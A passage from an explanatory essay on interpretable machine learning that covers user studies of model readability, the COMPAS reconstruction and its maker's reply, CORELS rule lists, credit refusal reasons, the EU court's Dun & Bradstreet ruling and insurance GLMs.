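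Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that showing fewer inputs helped, and they question whether the benefit of short models extends beyond the apartment experiments. But their participants judged which model was more accurate, which does not require simulating either. A person can know exactly how a model sets a price without knowing whether the price is right. The two results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that testing whether people can simulate a model is a poor substitute for testing directly whether they can judge its quality.

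The studies give little support to the idea that a readable model is enough to help people catch errors. Visible weights made people worse at catching them in three of the four apartment experiments, the exception being the one in which participants first made their own estimates. The data scientists missed most of the problems planted in the data, but they were experts in modelling, not necessarily in the subject of the data. A census expert might recognise the three names for federal jobs, and an estate agent would probably notice, without a red warning, that a one-bedroom apartment had three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that experts in a field might behave differently from their lay participants.

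The results on reliance conflict more clearly. In the apartment experiments, showing participants a short model didn't make them rely on it more when it was right, but showing them the weights often made them rely on it more when it was badly wrong. The data scientists trusted readable displays too much from the start. The difference may be partly because participants in three of the four apartment experiments first compared five or ten of the model's predictions with real prices, so they had seen how accurate it was. The data scientists had to decide whether a model was ready for use, and a professional-looking plot may have influenced that decision more.

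All these tasks were short. Slack's participants worked with at most five inputs and the apartment model had at most eight, so the results can't show how people would handle a scorecard with 50 inputs if they had a week to study it. A borrower's lawyer might spend that long, and might also learn from mistakes that a paid participant never hears about.

Inferring understanding from correct answers is also risky. Among the people who correctly worked out the small network's output, only 61% were also right about the effect of a change, and guessing would have given about 50%. The figure was 72% for logistic regression and 83% for the tree. Many people had evidently followed the network's worksheet to the right answer without learning how the network would respond to anything else.

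## Deployed models and the legal duty to explain them

The people in these experiments always saw a model or an explanation of one, but defendants and loan applicants often see neither, even when the model that scores them is simple. COMPAS is the best-documented case.

### What outsiders inferred about COMPAS

COMPAS computes one raw score for the risk of any new crime and another for violent crime, then converts each to a whole number from 1 to 10. The maker's guide for practitioners gives a formula for the violence score, which amounts to

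score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The guide doesn't give the weights. The last three terms are subscales that each combine the answers to several questions, and the guide lists the questions but not how the answers are combined. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to reconstruct the missing parts from public records in Broward County.

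They noted that, according to the guide, only the two ages can lower a score. At any given age, the lowest score should therefore belong to people whose first arrest was their latest one and who have no points on the subscales. If the formula is right, these lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age, but they form a bent one. An earlier version of the paper, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, estimates that the general score falls by 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year up to age 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

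This reasoning requires that, at most ages, the data include somebody with no subscale points. Rudin and colleagues couldn't check this for two of the subscales, because they had none of the answers about work, education or drug use. If all the older defendants had at least a few points in these areas, the line would bend even if the formula were linear.

The bend matters because ProPublica's analysis assumed that the effect of age was linear. A straight line fitted to this curve gives the youngest defendants scores that are too low, and Black defendants in Broward County were younger on average. A linear model can then make up the difference by giving race a weight, much as the earlier logistic model gave weight to irrelevant inputs when it couldn't represent a U-shape. After Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve, adding race to the other inputs reduced the prediction error of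 boosted trees only from 0.520 to 0.506. They conclude that COMPAS doesn't necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. It could still depend on race, or on something closely related to it, through the questions they couldn't see.

Secrecy also made it hard to tell whether individual scores were right. Some defendants with long or violent records had the lowest score, 1. Rudin and colleagues argue that this should happen only if somebody entered the data wrongly or left something out, but their argument relies on the guide, which they had found unreliable about age.

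After a parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, he found an error on his COMPAS form. He could see his inputs but not the formula, so he couldn't show that the error had affected his score.

### The maker's reply

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, now trades as equivant. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different study from 2018, the company denied that the risk score uses 137 inputs. It said the score uses six, and that most of the 137 are for assessing a defendant's needs. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) accept that the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137. The company presumably reaches its lower number by counting each subscale as one input.

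The correction weakens the earlier argument about typing errors. With 26 answers instead of 130, the share of forms with at least one mistake falls from 73% to 23%.

Northpointe also replied directly to the reconstruction. According to Rudin and colleagues, it described COMPAS as a logistic regression with a small set of transformed inputs. It called the formula in the guide "clearly informal" and said that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond the guide's scope. The reply comes close to confirming that the effect of age is nonlinear, and it suggests that COMPAS belongs to the family of models that the 2019 survey marks as needing no post hoc analysis.

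The company also pointed out that the reconstruction had mistakenly counted charges, while COMPAS counts arrests. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between criminal history and the score. Their earlier finding that criminal history seemed to matter surprisingly little may therefore have been partly an artefact. The company could have prevented this error, and probably ProPublica's, by publishing the formula.

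Northpointe's best argument is that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring process. If so, COMPAS can be a glass box for the agency while remaining a black box for the defendant. Rudin and colleagues reply that the agency isn't the person being scored. In *Loomis*, a 2016 case about a COMPAS score used at sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that any sentencing report with such a score must include a written notice to the judge that the company keeps secret how it weighs the factors.

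The court also stressed that the score was only advisory. But a judge who doesn't know how many points a defendant got for being 19 can't tell how much the score already reflects his youth. The judge might then count his age twice by considering it again, or give it too little weight by ignoring it.

### A rule list in place of COMPAS

The CORELS rule list was meant to test whether courts need a secret model at all. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, designed the algorithm to find the list with the lowest value of

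share of training cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules

They set λ to 0.005, so an extra rule has to improve accuracy on the training data by at least half a percentage point. The algorithm tests every list it could build from a fixed set of conditions, except for large groups of lists that it can prove are no better than the best one found so far. When it finishes, it has proved that no other list built from those conditions does better on the training data.

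Angelino and colleagues divided the Broward County records into ten parts, trained rule lists on nine and tested them on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS if a medium or high score counts as predicting an arrest. This half-point difference is negligible because the results varied by almost two percentage points from one part to another.

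In seven of the ten rounds, the algorithm found a list equivalent to Rudin's three-rule example, except that the second rule, for people with two or three prior offences, covered ages 21 and 22 instead of 21 to 23. In the other three rounds, the list had an additional rule that predicted an arrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three priors. The prediction for a 24-year-old with two priors would therefore depend on which tenth of the records the algorithm hadn't seen. Each version is readable, but a defendant who sees only one of them can't know that others exist.

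equivant complained that the 2018 study had tested a simple two-question scale on the same data that produced it. Angelino and colleagues tested their rules on separate records, but all the records came from one county, so the rules might do worse elsewhere. Even if a simple list matches COMPAS, both are wrong about a third of the time.

Being readable didn't make the list fairer. Like COMPAS, it wrongly predicted an arrest more often for Black defendants than for white ones, but with the list, anyone can see a likely reason. Its rules use age and the number of priors, and Black defendants in the data were younger and had an average of 4.4 priors, compared with 2.6 for white defendants.

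Angelino and colleagues don't recommend using these rules. They say the models can't guide policy because they aren't causal and ignore the different costs of wrongly detaining and wrongly releasing someone. Their study is good evidence that Broward County gained no accuracy from secrecy, but it doesn't test whether judges or defendants would understand the rules or use them well. Courts can also misapply a published model. The Public Safety Assessment has only nine factors and is fully public, but officials miscalculated it in serious cases, and a lawsuit followed.

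### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders have long used scorecards, which give points for each fact about an applicant and add them up. A scorecard is a linear model or a simple GAM, which makes it a standard example of a glass box. Yet under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons, and a total score doesn't tell the applicant which facts led to the refusal.

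Lenders usually find reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each input with a reference value and reporting the largest shortfalls. The lender has to choose the reference value. Suppose the pass mark is 150 and one applicant scores 120.

| Input | Maximum points | This applicant | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 100 | 50 | 80 | 58 |
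| Current debt | 55 | 30 | 50 | 47 |
| Length of credit history | 60 | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Total | 215 | 120 | 180 | 150 |

Compared with all applicants, she is 30 points short on payment history, 20 on debt and 10 on length of credit history, so the main reason is her payment history. Compared with those who just passed, she is short by 8, 17 and 5 points, so the main reason is her debt. Both reasons are true, and both come from the same scorecard.

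The choice could affect what she does next. She needs 30 more points. Improving her payment history could add up to 50, but paying off all her debt would add only 25. If the letter names debt as the main reason, she might pay off her debt and be refused again.

When the reference is all applicants, the shortfalls equal the SHAP values with the opposite sign, because SHAP also compares each contribution with its average. The lender is therefore producing a post hoc explanation of a glass-box model. The explanation is exact, but it depends on the choice of reference as well as the scorecard.

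The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has withdrawn some of its guidance on this duty. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau told lenders who use complex algorithms that they must still comply with the notice requirements, according to *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. The bureau withdrew the circular and dozens of other documents on 12 May 2025, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). Krieg DeVault reports that the bureau wanted to keep guidance only where it was lawful and reduced the burden of compliance. The withdrawal did not change the Act, so lenders still have to give reasons, whether they use a scorecard or a neural network.

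### Why a formula was not enough for an EU court

European law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what that means for a credit score. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness insufficient.

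When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result, the company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Taken literally, this describes about the simplest linear model possible, but it didn't help her, because she would also have needed to know how the company turned an address or a date of birth into a number. The statement may also not have been true of the score behind the refusal, since the information the company sent her indicated very good credit and that score indicated the opposite.

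An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive the data about her, the formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated with the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

The EU court, by contrast, held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, even if the calculation is complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the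 score that led to the refusal, including why it differed from the one based on equal weighting.

The court rejected a complex formula because it wouldn't be concise or intelligible enough. Under the judgment, a formula as short as Rudin's index card could therefore still count as an explanation, at least if the inputs are clear. A linear model with 500 inputs would presumably fail, although some authors call its explanation lossless.

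The suggestion about different data resembles the minimum-change query that Barceló and colleagues studied. The credit applicant above might be told that 30 more points for payment history would have been enough, and what payment record would earn them. A lender with a neural network could also give such answers by changing one input at a time and rerunning the model. So the law doesn't require a glass box, but the words "actually applied" seem to rule out a surrogate that reaches the same result in a different way.

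Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The court also found Austria's general rule against access in such cases incompatible with EU law. If American courts used a similar procedure, a judge in a COMPAS case could examine the formula even if the defendant couldn't.

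The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them, such as banks, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. If a decision based on that output significantly harms someone, such as a borrower, Article 86 gives that person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect before then.

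None of these rules requires anyone to test whether the borrower understood the explanation. A court can decide whether a letter is concise and lists the right data, but a letter that meets both standards could still leave the borrower unable to predict what would change the decision. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, many people couldn't work through a small logistic regression even with step-by-step instructions.

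### Why insurers and regulators still prefer simple models

If even simple models need explanations, institutions must have other reasons for preferring them. In *Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing*, Kuo and Lupton (2020) describe such reasons for car and home insurance, where the generalized linear model (GLM) is standard. A GLM applies a fixed transformation to a weighted sum, and logistic regression is one example. Kuo and Lupton want to free actuaries "from the confines of linear models", so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate the advantages of GLMs.

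One advantage of a GLM is that other people can check it. American actuarial standards require a report to be clear enough for another qualified actuary to judge whether the work is reasonable. Under state regulators' guidance, reviewers should also confirm that each input has an intuitive or demonstrable relationship to the insurer's costs. With a simple GLM, a reviewer can start with the sign and size of each weight. As the asthma example showed, a surprising sign may reveal that there is a problem with the data, though not what the problem is.

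A GLM is also easier to reproduce. Actuaries usually fit it with one of a few standard methods, so a reviewer with the same data can normally refit it and get the same weights. Lipton's algorithmic transparency, which seemed to have little to do with understanding a trained model, has a practical use here. Kuo and Lupton say that for many other machine learning models, the details of training matter as much as the model's form and the data, because the algorithm may not find the best parameters. A reviewer would need to know those details to judge the result.

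Stability is a weaker reason. A linear model with a few unrelated inputs should change little when the insurer adds a year of data, but if the inputs are correlated, the weights can change a lot. Three of the ten CORELS lists have an extra rule, so other short models can change too.

These benefits go mainly to experts, and even experts find GLMs difficult. In a 2017 survey by the association of state insurance regulators, regulators most often cited the complexity of filings or a lack of resources or expertise as what hindered their reviews of GLMs and other predictive models. Thirty-three wanted help reviewing GLMs, compared with 34 for more advanced methods.

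Customers ask different questions from regulators. Kuo and Lupton suggest that drivers want to know why they pay more than a colleague with a similar car, but may not care exactly how the insurer calculates their premium. A small GLM can make such a difference in premium easy to explain. Suppose it predicts the logarithm of the average claim, and the weight on age is −0.01. If two drivers differ only in age, the other terms cancel, and the model predicts an average claim about 10% lower for the one who is ten years older.

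But a GLM can include terms that multiply inputs together. In one of Kuo and Lupton's examples, the driver's age appears alone, multiplied by the car's age, and in a term that applies only to men. If the first weight is −0.01 and the second is 0.002, an extra year of age lowers a woman's expected claim by about 1% when her car is new, but raises it by about 1% when her car is ten years old. The model is still linear in its weights and has no hidden layers, but the insurer can't tell whether being older raises or lowers her expected claim without knowing her car's age.
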